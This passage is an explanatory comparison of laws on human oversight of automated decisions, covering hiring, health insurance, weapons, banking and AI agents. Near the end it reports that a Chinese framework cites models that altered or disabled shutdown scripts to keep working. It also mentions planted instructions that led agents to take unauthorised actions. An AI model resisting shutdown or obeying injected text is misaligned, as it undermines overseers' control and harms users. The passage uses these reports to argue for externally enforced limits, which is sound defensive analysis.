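Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract. The platform must give written reasons for such a decision by the day it takes effect and provide a contact person with whom the worker can discuss the facts. If the worker requests a review, the platform has two weeks to send a precise and substantiated reply. It must correct a decision that violated the worker's rights or, if that is impossible, offer compensation. The employees who oversee the system must have the authority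 to override it. The platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so, a more explicit protection for overseers than any other law in this comparison provides.

A directive generally does not bind private companies until national law implements it, so couriers in a country that missed the deadline may have to rely on Article 22 and existing employment law for now.

### Notice, explanation and review in Colorado

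Under the ADMT Act, a company must notify people before it uses covered technology, though a prominent public notice is enough. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to describe in plain language what it decided and what part the technology played. It must also explain how to obtain further details, correct false data and request a human review. The right to correction covers facts such as an employment date, but not scores or predictions. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that people also cannot opt out of the technology.

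Under the Act, the reviewer must be trained for the task and have the authority to approve, modify or override the decision. The reviewer must also consider relevant primary evidence, understand the tool's limitations and the main factors behind its output, and not default to that output. Crenshaw's letter argues that the statute requires only a trained individual with the authority to override, but this omits the requirements that a token reviewer would not meet.

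Staney reports that the adopted rules give the company 10 days to confirm receipt of a request and 45 days to complete the review. Under the rules, AI "may not assist" in the review, so a reviewer may have to work without even an AI summary of the file.

Companies owe a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The August draft, published as the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), listed seven factors for deciding this:

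- the type of review;
- the size of the harm;
- whether the company can reverse the decision;
- the value of looking at the available evidence;
- the company's size and capacity;
- the additional cost and technical feasibility;
- the availability of qualified reviewers.

The draft put the burden of proof on the company and presumed that a review was reasonable when a denial of a basic human need was severe and irreversible. Its example was a landlord who refused to renew a lease because a tool counted rule violations that an investigation had cleared the tenant of. Running the tool again would be useless because it would still lack the investigation's result, so the reviewer has to read the tenant's evidence. Later versions replaced this draft, so a company should check its review procedure against the final text.

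The new Act largely exempts some organisations. Most health-care organisations covered by the federal health privacy law have only limited duties, except when they make employment decisions. Insurers that fall under Colorado's separate rules on algorithms count as compliant for their insurance business. According to a commentary on Mondaq, banks have less protection than before because the new Act dropped conditional exemptions that the 2024 Act gave some federally regulated companies. But creditors can combine the Act's disclosures with the notices that federal credit law already requires.

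Only the attorney general can enforce these rights. A company normally gets 60 days to fix a violation that can be remedied, unless it acted knowingly or repeatedly. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that at the hearing on 26 October, banking and technology groups complained about the short preparation time and possible conflicts with existing laws, while EPIC and two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules. Staney also mentions a court order in xAI's lawsuit that suspends enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules. That suit challenges the 2024 Act, so a company would be unwise to rely on the order.

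### An opt-out or an appeal in California

A California business that uses ADMT for a significant decision must tell people beforehand and explain on request how the technology processed their information and how the business used the output. It must also either let people opt out, in which case it needs another way to decide, or let them appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision.

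For a large employer, offering an appeal is probably cheaper than offering an opt-out. An opt-out means running a second selection process from the start, even for people the software would have accepted, while only people with a complaint are likely to appeal. Applicants who distrust the software may prefer the opt-out, but the business chooses which to offer.

Hiring has an exception that may leave an applicant with neither. It applies if the business uses the technology solely to assess the person's ability to do the job, and if the technology works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. A computer-marked typing test could meet these conditions, but a screener that predicts how long an applicant will stay could not, because willingness to stay is different from ability. A company using a tool that measures how closely a CV resembles those of past employees would first have to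 show that the resemblance is related to ability.

### One rejected applicant

Elena applies for a job stocking shelves at the supermarket chain. The screener scores her 41 out of 100 because it misreads a three-year career break, and a recruiter rejects her after eight seconds without opening her CV.

In the EU, the recruiter's click does not count as meaningful involvement, so Article 22 applies and the chain needs a legal ground for the automated rejection. The 2018 guidelines accept that a company with tens of thousands of applications may need software to produce a shortlist, but a chain with 80 applicants for a shop job would struggle to argue this. If the chain has no legal ground, the rejection was unlawful, and Elena can complain to the data protection authority or go to court. If it has one, she can explain the career break to a person who must be able to change the decision.

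In Colorado, eight seconds of work is not enough for the chain to rebut the presumption. It must give Elena a disclosure within 30 days. It probably must also give her a human review, because it is a large company and the review is simple. She cannot sue under the ADMT Act if it refuses, although discrimination law still applies.

In California, Elena's rights depend mainly on the hiring exception. If the screener meets its conditions, she can find out how the chain used her score but cannot demand that anyone reconsider it. In China, she can ask the chain for an explanation and refuse the decision. The law does not specify what happens after she refuses. The sensible reading is that a person must then decide, but the law sets no deadline or standard for that person. If the chain rejects her request, she can sue.

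Suppose the recruiter had instead spent six minutes on her CV and reached the same wrong conclusion:

| | Rejection after eight seconds | Rejection after a real review |
|---|---|---|
| EU (GDPR) | Human intervention and a right to contest | No rights under Article 22 |
| Colorado | Explanation, correction of data, and human review if commercially reasonable | None of these, if the employer can prove the independent review |
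| California | Explanation, plus an opt-out or appeal unless the hiring exception applies | No rights under the ADMT rules |
| China | Explanation and a right to refuse | Possibly an explanation, but no right to refuse |

Elena has fewer rights after the more careful rejection, even though the mistake harms her just as much. The rationale is that a real review has already given her most of what an appeal would. This is only partly convincing, because she had no chance to explain the career break. In the EU, Article 86 of the AI Act will fill some of the gap by giving people a right to an explanation of a high-risk AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements, even if a recruiter made the decision with the system's help. It should have little effect before the high-risk rules start in December 2027, and it does not give people a right to have the decision reviewed.

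### What the reviews cost

Crenshaw also complained that Colorado had published no quantitative analysis of what its rules would cost. A company can roughly estimate the cost of the reviews themselves by multiplying the number of rejections by the share of people who request a review, the time each review takes and the hourly cost of staff. If a chain rejects 4,000 applicants, 5% of them request a review and each review takes 20 minutes, the reviews take about 67 hours in total. At €40 an hour, they cost less than €2,700, or 67 cents per rejected applicant.

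Both assumptions could be wrong:

| Share of 4,000 who ask | 10 minutes each | 20 minutes each | 60 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (40 people) | 7 hours | 13 hours | 40 hours |
| 5% (200 people) | 33 hours | 67 hours | 200 hours |
| 20% (800 people) | 133 hours | 267 hours | 800 hours |

The share of applicants who request a review could rise quickly if they let AI assistants write the requests, since asking would then take almost no effort. If 800 requests arrived at once and each needed an hour, meeting Colorado's 45-day limit would take between three and four full-time reviewers. The ban on AI assistance in reviews makes it hard for them to work faster. These figures also leave out notices, training and records, which cost money even if nobody requests a review.

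The chain could instead have a recruiter review every application properly before rejecting anyone, and so avoid most of these laws. At six minutes each, the 4,000 rejected applications would take 400 hours. Reviewing rejections only on request would take less time if fewer than 30% of rejected applicants asked and each review took 20 minutes, or if fewer than 10% asked and each took 60 minutes. Based on staff time alone, most employers would do better to accept that the law covers them and handle the requests well.

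However, reviews on request find few of a tool's mistakes. If the screener wrongly rejects 2% of the 4,000, that is 80 people. If they are no more likely than anyone else to request a review, only four will get one. When a reviewer finds that the tool misread Elena's career break, the chain should search its logs for everyone with a similar gap and review those cases too. A right to review on request does not by itself require the chain to do this, but the search takes little work and may help far more people than the original review.

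### Does individual review treat people less equally?

Lenders object to human review because of its cost and, on more principled grounds, because it can make decisions inconsistent. A credit model applies the same criteria to everyone, so two people with the same data get the same answer. Once employees can make exceptions, the answer also depends on who asks and who reviews the case. US bank examiners have long treated discretionary overrides of credit scores as a possible source of discrimination. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, recruiters and bankers brought their own preferences to such decisions.

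The problem can arise even if every reviewer is fair. Suppose a bank refuses loans to 1,000 people in each of two neighbourhoods. In the richer one, 10% request a review, and in the poorer one, 2% do. If reviewers reverse 30% of the refusals they review in both, 30 people in the richer neighbourhood get their loan and six in the poorer one do.

The usual reply is that a review should correct errors and leave the bank's criteria alone. Colorado's August draft gave the example of a store refusing a shopper a credit card at the checkout. The reviewer checks that the software worked properly, sees that the shopper's credit score was below the required minimum, and confirms the refusal. The draft required nothing more. Under this approach, a bank would help a customer whose file contains somebody else's debt, but would not make an exception for a persuasive one. The customer with the wrong debt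 on file was not being treated equally, because the bank was applying its criteria to false data.

This reply works well for factual errors but less well where the criteria themselves are the problem, as when a model penalises all career breaks. If a reviewer waives the rule for Elena alone, the next applicant with the same gap can fairly complain. The lenders are right that an individual exception is a poor solution here. It is better to change the rule for everybody and reopen the earlier cases. Correcting errors also does not remove differences in who asks for a review. A bank can reduce those differences by making requests easy, reviewing a random sample of refusals where nobody requested a review, and comparing the results by neighbourhood or other relevant group.

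## Decisions that the law reserves for a qualified person

After the supermarket's screening software rejected Elena, she could at best get a person to review her case. Some laws instead require a person to make the decision, usually someone of a specified profession or rank, and let software only prepare the case. American law relies on such rules more than on general duties of oversight, especially in medicine. The federal rules for government agencies, banks and weapons are much less clear about who decides an individual case, although people often group them with these laws.

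### Refusals of care in California

When a doctor in California asks a health insurer to cover an operation, the insurer checks whether it is medically necessary. Insurers denied about a quarter of all claims in the year before the state regulated AI in these checks, according to West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance* (2025). The law, SB 1120, took effect on 1 January 2025, according to Open Minds' *California Requires AI-Assisted Medical Necessity Decisions To Be Supervised*.

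The text in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024) prohibits software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another licensed health professional "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues" may do so, after considering the requesting doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. It is unclear whether the competence requirement also applies to physicians. If it doesn't, a physician could deny care outside their specialty, as when a dermatologist reviews a request for heart surgery.

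The software may sort requests and recommend an answer. It is probably also allowed to approve care by itself, because the sentence that lets only a professional make "a determination of medical necessity" refers back to a provision that covers only denials and modifications. Treating approvals and refusals differently makes sense, because a wrong refusal can harm a patient's health, while a wrong approval mostly costs the insurer money.

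The ban on delay is harder to apply. Suppose an insurer's software approves 80% of requests within seconds and sends the rest to physicians, who take four business days. The software has not denied any requests, but the patients whose requests it sent to physicians wait longer. Insurers have up to five business days for ordinary requests and 72 hours for urgent ones, so this insurer can argue that four days is not a delay. Its argument would be weaker if the software had sent those requests to physicians because they were expensive.

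The insurer must ensure that the software uses the patient's own clinical information and not only group data. State inspectors may examine the software. A refusal sent to the patient's doctor must include the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. A vendor should therefore show that professional the whole file, not just a score and a "deny" button, and block the letter until they have made a decision under their own login.

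### Advice to clinicians, therapy and prescriptions

Under US federal law, software that advises clinicians is not a medical device, and so needs no authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information about patients or similar material, and its recommendations must be for health professionals. Those professionals must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software.

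This exemption gives developers a commercial reason to leave the decision to a clinician. A tool that suggests an antibiotic and shows the guideline and laboratory values behind the suggestion may qualify, but one that reads X-rays does not, even if it explains its output well. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance, including for tools that offer a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate. The exemption depends on what a clinician could review, so a tool keeps it even if busy doctors accept every suggestion.

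Illinois goes further for therapy, where a law in force since August 2025 bars AI from making therapeutic decisions or conducting therapy with clients. A licensed therapist may use AI for scheduling and notes, and must review and approve any treatment plan it drafts. The law exempts self-help material that does not purport to be therapy, so whether the law covers a "wellness coach" chatbot depends heavily on what its maker promises and what the chatbot does in conversation. Nevada also restricts AI in mental health care.

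Since 2022, China's trial rules on online medical care have required doctors to see patients themselves and have barred AI from impersonating or replacing doctors. Doctors must also write prescriptions themselves, because the rules forbid AI from generating them automatically. A hospital's software may still collect the patient's history beforehand. In ordinary care, the Law on Doctors likewise requires doctors to examine patients personally before treating them.

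### Federal agencies

The White House budget office's current memorandum on agencies' use of AI appears to be M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), issued in April 2025. It defines AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on matters such as rights, safety or access to benefits, even if a person makes the final decision. An agency therefore cannot avoid the requirements for high-impact AI merely by adding a reviewer. The memorandum presumes that many uses are high-impact, including fraud detection in public services and screening of job applicants.

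Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document seven practices for such systems, including testing, operator training and "human oversight, intervention, and accountability". They must offer the people affected a timely human review and an appeal "when appropriate". An agency must stop using a system that does not comply unless the system has a waiver, which only the agency's chief AI officer can grant.

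The memorandum requires a named official to accept the risk of using the system, but it does not specify who must make the decision to refuse a claim for benefits. The official signs the impact assessment after a colleague who had no part in developing the system has reviewed it. The official will probably never see the claimant whose payments stop, but can answer for the system's overall error rate, which no caseworker controls.

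The memorandum exempts small, short pilots if the chief AI officer certifies them, and it does not cover AI in national security systems. It also creates no rights for the public, so a claimant cannot sue an agency for ignoring it.

### Banks

On 17 April 2026, US banking regulators replaced most of their 2011 guidance on model risk with new guidance, SR 26-2, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). The new guidance is in effect but not binding. Supervisors will not criticize a bank simply for departing from the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, but they can still act against unsafe practices. The guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

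SR 26-2 does not reserve any decision for a person. Its closest provision is "effective challenge", in which experts with enough independence and influence examine a model critically and get it changed where necessary. These experts assess the model rather than individual borrowers, so the guidance allows a statistical model to refuse loans without a loan officer.

A footnote confirms the reported exclusion of generative and agentic AI, which it describes as "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance can therefore cover only part of a product. For example, a language model might read an applicant's bank statements and pass a monthly income figure to a conventional credit model. The guidance covers the credit model, including the quality of its inputs, but not the language model that produced the figure. If the language model mistakes a one-off gift for salary, the credit model may work correctly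 and still approve a loan the applicant cannot repay.

Under the footnote, banks are to use their own risk management for excluded tools. An opinion article, American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, objects that this leaves bankers to sort out many problems themselves, especially with AI agents. CRA reports that the regulators plan to ask for information on both technologies. Until they publish something more specific, a vendor of language models should expect banks to ask the same questions they already ask about other models.

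### Weapons and "appropriate levels of human judgment"

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), binds the department and its armed forces. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to leave commanders and operators room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate" and does not require a person to approve every shot. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A person may therefore exercise judgment earlier, for example when a captain switches on a ship's defences against incoming missiles.

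NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes the Pentagon as saying that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". This is accurate only if a person who switches the weapon on counts as being in the loop.

A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected. The operator may select a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a certain model. Because the definition depends on intended use, the same hardware could be classified as autonomous or semi-autonomous. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, complains that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The classification matters because most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, while semi-autonomous weapons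 and some defensive systems do not.

The builder must supply an interface that trained operators readily understand, with clear feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for turning functions on and off. If the weapon can't complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended, it must stop or prompt for further input. Tests before fielding must show that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

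These details come from the 2023 text and may have changed, so contractors should check for a newer version. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update by 3 September to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how it would protect soldiers and allies if the revision shortened testing or limited human judgment. Trump's order also calls for contracts that prevent vendors from disabling mission-critical systems without federal approval, according to a summary by Small Wars Journal (2026). A vendor may therefore have to build a stop function for the military that the vendor itself cannot use without that approval.

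Congress may define the phrase instead. A Senate committee's draft defence bill would require operator supervision, a way to intervene or terminate, manual fail-safes and records of how the system selected targets, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill would also prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The office that would have to test the weapons under realistic conditions faces a proposed budget cut of two thirds.

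| Rule | Who decides | What the software may do beforehand | What its builder needs to provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | A licensed physician or other competent professional, if the answer is not a plain approval | Sort, summarise and recommend | The patient's full file, a record of who decided, access for inspectors |
| Illinois therapy law | A licensed therapist | Paperwork and draft treatment plans | An approval step, and no therapy by chatbot |
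| FDA exemption | The clinician | Recommend | The data, sources and logic behind each recommendation |
| Chinese rules on online care | The treating doctor | Collect and organise information | Verification of the doctor's identity, records of the consultation |
| Memorandum M-25-21 | An official accepts the system's risk; nobody specific decides each case | Decide cases, with suitable oversight | Access for testing, a summary of the data, a fail-safe where practicable |
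| SR 26-2 | Nobody specific | Whatever the bank and other laws allow | Information on design, development data and performance |
| Directive 3000.09 | Senior officials approve most new autonomous weapons; commanders and operators use them | Select and engage targets after activation, within set limits | A clear interface, a way to deactivate functions, evidence from tests |

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

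Utah is testing a gradual handover of a reserved decision to AI. On 5 October 2026 it began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (October 2026). The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

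A physician decides on the prescription for only the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician can correct a mistake, perhaps after the patient has started using the cream. After those 500, physicians may never see most patients' prescriptions.

If the physician finds no serious mistake in *n* cases, the highest rate of serious mistakes *p* still plausible at 95% confidence follows from (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. It is about 3% for 100 patients and about 0.6% for 500. That may be acceptable for a mild skin cream, but not for a blood thinner. The calculation assumes that the physician notices every mistake, that later patients resemble the earlier ones, and that the company does not change the model. Because of this last assumption, the pilot should return to its first stage after a major update.

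The number of patients is a poor measure of the quality of the approvals. A physician who has seen 90 sensible prescriptions may read the next ten less carefully. Planting a few errors would reveal this. Even so, a staged pilot, unlike a permanent rule, produces evidence about whether the law still needs to reserve the decision for a physician. The short list also limits the possible harm, even if the physician isn't paying attention. China's ban on automatic prescriptions would probably rule out even the first stage.

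### The strike on a school in Minab

In the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, a strike on a school in Minab killed about 120 children. Maven, an AI-enabled system from Palantir, had helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

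Directive 3000.09 may not apply to software that proposes targets to officers, who then order a strike with an ordinary missile, because the directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems. The budget office's memorandum does not apply, since it excludes national security systems. The law of war still obliges the people who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target. They keep the decision, but neither the directive nor the memorandum clearly requires the software's developer to help them make it well.

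A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but that rate does not prove that officers merely confirmed what the software proposed. Fifty teams working in parallel would have had 72 minutes per target, and planners may have prepared many of the targets long before. An investigator would need to know how long people spent on this target and what information they had.

If the information was out of date, even a careful officer might have approved the strike, because a person who sees only the same old records as the software cannot correct them. A developer can reduce this risk by showing the age of every image and record, and by blocking approval until somebody has checked a recent source. Ignored warnings are a different failure that a better screen may not fix, because somebody had the right information and it did not change the decision.

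### When the person mostly confirms

A physician who confirms 99% of an accurate system's recommendations may be doing the job well, provided the physician would notice the 1% that should be rejected. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had signed more than 300,000 payment denials over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that the process concerned payment after treatment and did not deny anyone care.

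At about 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take about 100 hours to review. At six minutes each, they would take 30,000 hours, or roughly 100 full-time doctors working for two months. Proper review therefore limits how many refusals an insurer can afford to issue, even if the doctors rarely disagree with the software.

SB 1120 would not allow a review of 1.2 seconds, because nobody can consider a recommendation, a medical history and individual circumstances in that time. But the law sets no minimum time, and an inspector who sees only signatures cannot tell how carefully a doctor reviewed each case. A vendor can provide evidence of this by logging which documents the doctor opened and for how long. The telephone number in the refusal letter also gives doctors a reason to read the file, because they may have to explain a refusal to a colleague.

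Supporters also value reserved decisions because they make a person responsible. In a statement about SB 1120, the California State Senate promised that "the human element will always determine quality medical treatments". The Pentagon told NOTUS that responsibility for the lawful use of AI rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". This is fair to operators who had the time and information to refuse. For those who did not, it comes close to what Green objects to, which is that oversight rules shift blame to the employee who used the tool. If an organisation cannot give its staff enough time for each case, strictly limiting what the software may do, as Utah does with its short list of treatments, is likely to protect people better than requiring another signature.

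## What an AI agent may do without asking its user

The user of an AI agent may never have a single recommendation to accept or reject, as a physician checking an insurer's software does. Suppose an office manager at the supermarket chain tells a travel and expenses agent to get four buyers to a trade fair in Lyon. The agent looks up trains, compares hotels, holds a fare, pays, writes to the hotel about a late arrival and files the receipts. This may take forty steps, most of them trivial. Each booking can look sensible on its own, and one buyer can still arrive in Lyon after the meeting has ended.

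Rules for AI systems that give advice depend on a person being able to read the output before anything happens. A recruiter can disregard a candidate's score, but when an agent acts, its output is the action itself, such as making a payment or sending an e-mail. Laws on automated decisions also fit agents badly, because they apply to a single important decision about a person, and a hotel booking rarely is one. Chinese regulators started from the difference between advising and acting. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) attributes privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control over agents' behaviour to their high autonomy and extensive permissions.

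### Three kinds of decision in the Agent Opinions

The Cyberspace Administration issued the Agent Opinions on 8 May 2026 with China's planning commission and industry ministry, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). Most of the 38 items promote agents, and they cover 19 areas of use, from scientific research to public tenders. Item 6 calls for clear boundaries between decisions reserved for the user, decisions that need the user's authorisation, and decisions that the agent may take itself, according to the full translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*. Users must keep the right to know what the agent does autonomously and the final say over it. The agent must not exceed what the user has authorised.

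Item 6 does not assign specific actions to the three tiers. As Geopolitechs points out, product teams will have to work out whether an agent may place orders, make payments, delete files or e-mail customers. A careless developer could put nearly everything in the third tier and mention it in the terms of use. That would defeat the purpose of the item, but the Opinions do not expressly rule it out.

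The middle tier is ambiguous as well. The text allows "authorisation" to mean either a tap on the screen before each purchase or a one-time general permission to book any hotel under €180 a night. The first reading can produce dozens of requests a day, while under the second the user sees few purchases in advance.

The user can also lose the final say even when the agent reports what it did. If the agent buys a non-refundable ticket and reports it an hour later, the office manager can no longer decide whether to buy it. The most sensible reading is that an agent may act alone only if the user can still undo the result or the result is too small to matter. One readable summary at the end of the day probably serves the right to know better than 150 notifications.

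In a company, it isn't obvious whether the user is the office manager, who gives the instructions, or the employer, who pays. The Opinions do not address this. It would be reasonable for the employer to set limits that the office manager cannot raise, and for the office manager to decide within them.

### Records, filing, testing and recall

Item 7 calls for rules and guardrails built into agents. It also encourages work on blockchain and similar technologies to make agents' behaviour verifiable and traceable in "key application scenarios". This is a research aim and does not oblige every developer to keep a particular log. Blockchain can make a record hard to alter later but does not ensure that it was accurate when entered, so a well-protected ordinary log would be enough for most office software.

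A useful log would show the user's instruction, the permission the agent relied on, each outside service it called, the data it sent and received, and the result. If the company records only the final payment, it cannot tell whether a booking site gave the wrong price or the agent misunderstood the office manager.

Item 11 divides agents by where they are used and how much harm they could do. In sensitive sectors and key industries, the Cyberspace Administration and the sector's own regulator are to decide which uses to permit and apply measures such as filing, testing and product recalls in line with existing laws and standards. Agents for everyday entertainment and office work face lighter oversight, mostly through self-assessment, reporting, platform rules and industry self-regulation. Another item supports mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, media and public security.

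The travel and expenses agent probably belongs with office work, even though it spends money, because the Opinions list bill payment next to office work among the everyday uses they promote. An agent that approves loans at a bank will probably get much closer attention, and Geopolitechs predicts that the cost of entering such markets will rise with the risk of the use.

The Opinions do not explain how to recall an agent. A provider would presumably have to disable the faulty version, cancel its passwords and access rights, and hand its unfinished tasks to people. If the provider only switches off the servers, the four buyers may be left with tickets to Lyon but no return tickets. The provider therefore needs to plan a safe way to stop the agent, as does the operator of the water pumps discussed earlier.

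### Did the Agent Opinions take effect in July?

The Agent Opinions contain no start date and no penalties. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued implementation opinions on standardised application and innovative development* (2026) records only their adoption on 8 May. Some commentators say the Opinions became enforceable on 15 July 2026, but that is the start date of separate rules on human-like AI services, which ban virtual partner services for minors, as the newsletter AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports. The documents are easy to confuse because articles often discuss them together. For instance, Zhao (2026), in *China's new AI rules*, presents AI ethics, agents and human-like AI as three regulatory developments of July.

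The Opinions are government policy and do not bind companies, but companies must still follow the law. For example, an agent that sends a buyer's passport number to the wrong hotel may violate the personal information law.

Binding rules may follow the Opinions. In a report by the Chinese magazine Caixin, summarised in China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, the lawyer Wang Xinrui describes the Opinions as a supporting document for the government's "AI+" programme. Wang thinks they are aimed at public bodies, state-owned companies and large platforms, and that narrow laws could address typical risks as products change. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026), an overview from late October, links this year's stricter enforcement to the labelling of AI-generated content and new rules for particular sectors.

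Technical standards may also shape what agents can do in China. The China Software Industry Association's *Security requirements for action of artificial intelligence agent* (2025) appeared seven months before the Opinions, but an association's standard is normally voluntary. AI Safety in China also reports that a major standards body has published a 90-page study of agent safety, which maps 11 threats and proposes eight new standards. Developers who sell agents in China should follow this work, because a regulator that wants to test agents will need criteria for doing so.

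### Framework 3.0 and its appendix on agents

In September, the standards committee TC260 published Framework 3.0, which includes an "Agentic AI risk management framework" (Appendix 2). The whole document is voluntary. However, in an interview excerpted in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng calls Framework 3.0 a benchmark that regulators may follow when they supervise AI products. A company that departs from it should therefore be able to explain why.

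The main text of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) sorts the risks that such a framework has to manage into four groups. Each can be applied to the trip to Lyon:

- Identity and permissions. If the agent logs in with the office manager's own password, it can do everything the office manager can, including approve expense claims. Anyone who steals the password can do the same.
- Reasoning and planning. The agent may take "find the cheapest route" literally and book a journey with four changes, or an outsider may give it a different goal.
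- Tools and outside services. A booking service may return false data, or a plug-in may contain malicious code.
- Memory. The agent may remember an old bank account, mix up two buyers, or keep passport numbers long after it needs them.

Permission tiers help most with the first group. They help less with the others, because an agent that misunderstands its task can do damage without exceeding its permissions. For example, it may book a trip to the wrong city at an acceptable price. A spending limit reduces the loss, but someone still has to notice the mistake.

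Framework 3.0 also grades AI risks by the setting, the system's level of intelligence and the scale of use. Scale matters because an error that books one unnecessary hotel room a week is a nuisance in an office of twenty, but the same error in an agent with two million users could book every hotel room in Lyon.

According to Geopolitechs, many Chinese experts think people can always restrain agents with computing quotas, credit ceilings, access permissions and shutdown mechanisms. Framework 3.0 is less confident, and cites reports of models that altered or disabled shutdown scripts to continue a task. Limits on an office agent are therefore safer where the agent cannot change them. If a language model is only instructed to "never spend more than €2,000 a day", other text may outweigh that instruction. If the company's bank refuses payments above €2,000, the agent cannot make them even if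 somebody persuades it to try. Zhao mentions attacks in which planted instructions led agents to perform unauthorised actions.

### How EU and US rules reach agents

The EU AI Act has no category for agents and no equivalent of the three tiers. It applies to an agent based on the agent's use, its model or its contact with people. The travel and expenses agent is not high-risk, so Article 14 does not require its maker to add an approval step or a stop button. If the chain uses the same agent to rank applicants, the high-risk duties will apply once they take effect, whether or not the agent has an approval button.

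The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models fall on the company that supplies the model. When the European Commission decides whether a model has systemic risk, it can take into account the model's autonomy and the tools it can use, but that decision does not determine what a particular agent may buy. Article 50 requires the provider of a system that interacts directly with people to design it so that they learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. An agent's messages to a hotel receptionist should therefore probably make clear that software wrote them. These rules do not require the agent to ask its user before it spends €600, although payment law may require the account holder to authenticate the payment.

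In the United States, the most relevant federal work is technical and voluntary. In February 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on the identity and authorisation of software and AI agents. The paper discusses how to adapt existing identity standards, such as those that let one application use another without knowing the user's password. Its questions include how to give an agent only the access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do, and how to link an agent's actions to the person who authorised them.

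Developers need to address both computer security, where NIST started, and the user's authority, where the Chinese departments started. The right to the final say gives a user little control if the company's systems cannot distinguish the user from the agent. An agent should therefore have its own account, with fewer rights than its user's. The Opinions include similar plans to explore platforms where agents would register a digital identity and declare their capabilities.

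### Ten actions of a travel and expenses agent

Singapore's framework for agents is a practical starting point. It advises organisations to assess what actions an agent can take, whether they can be reversed, and how much autonomy the agent has, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New Governance Frameworks Offer a Roadmap for Managing Risks* (2026). The table applies these criteria and the three Chinese tiers to the office manager's agent. The figures are invented and represent a busy day for an office manager who looks after a team of twenty.

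| Action | Times a day | Who decides | Limit, expiry and reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for trains, flights and hotels | 60 | Agent | No payment; no names or passport data in searches |
| Match receipts to card payments and draft claims | 45 | Agent | The office manager can edit every draft |
| Put trips in colleagues' calendars | 15 | Agent | Easy to correct |
| Hold a fare without charge | 12 | Agent | The hold lapses after 24 hours |
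| E-mail a hotel or conference organiser | 10 | Agent, with the user's authorisation | Standing permission for arrival times and invoices, renewed every three months; an e-mail cannot be recalled |
| Book a refundable hotel room | 8 | Agent, with the user's authorisation | Standing permission up to €180 a night and €2,000 a day, until the trip ends; free cancellation |
| Buy a non-refundable ticket | 6 | Agent, with the user's authorisation | Approval for each ticket; lapses after 30 minutes or if the price rises |
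| Change or cancel a booking for a fee | 3 | Agent, with the user's authorisation | Approval for each change; the fee is lost |
| Approve an expense claim for payment | 5 | User only | The agent may prepare the file; the money is hard to recover |
| Change the bank account for a reimbursement | 1 | User only | The agent has no access; a common target for fraud |

The daily limit on hotels matters more than the limit per night, because without it an agent stuck in a loop could make a hundred bookings, each within its permission. The expiry date matters because people forget what they have allowed. An agent that received permission to book rooms for a trade fair in March should not still be able to use that permission in September.

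Some actions can be undone only for a limited time. The hotel room is refundable when the agent books it, but perhaps not after six o'clock on the day before arrival. After such a deadline, the office manager can no longer undo the booking, so the daily summary should list approaching deadlines first.

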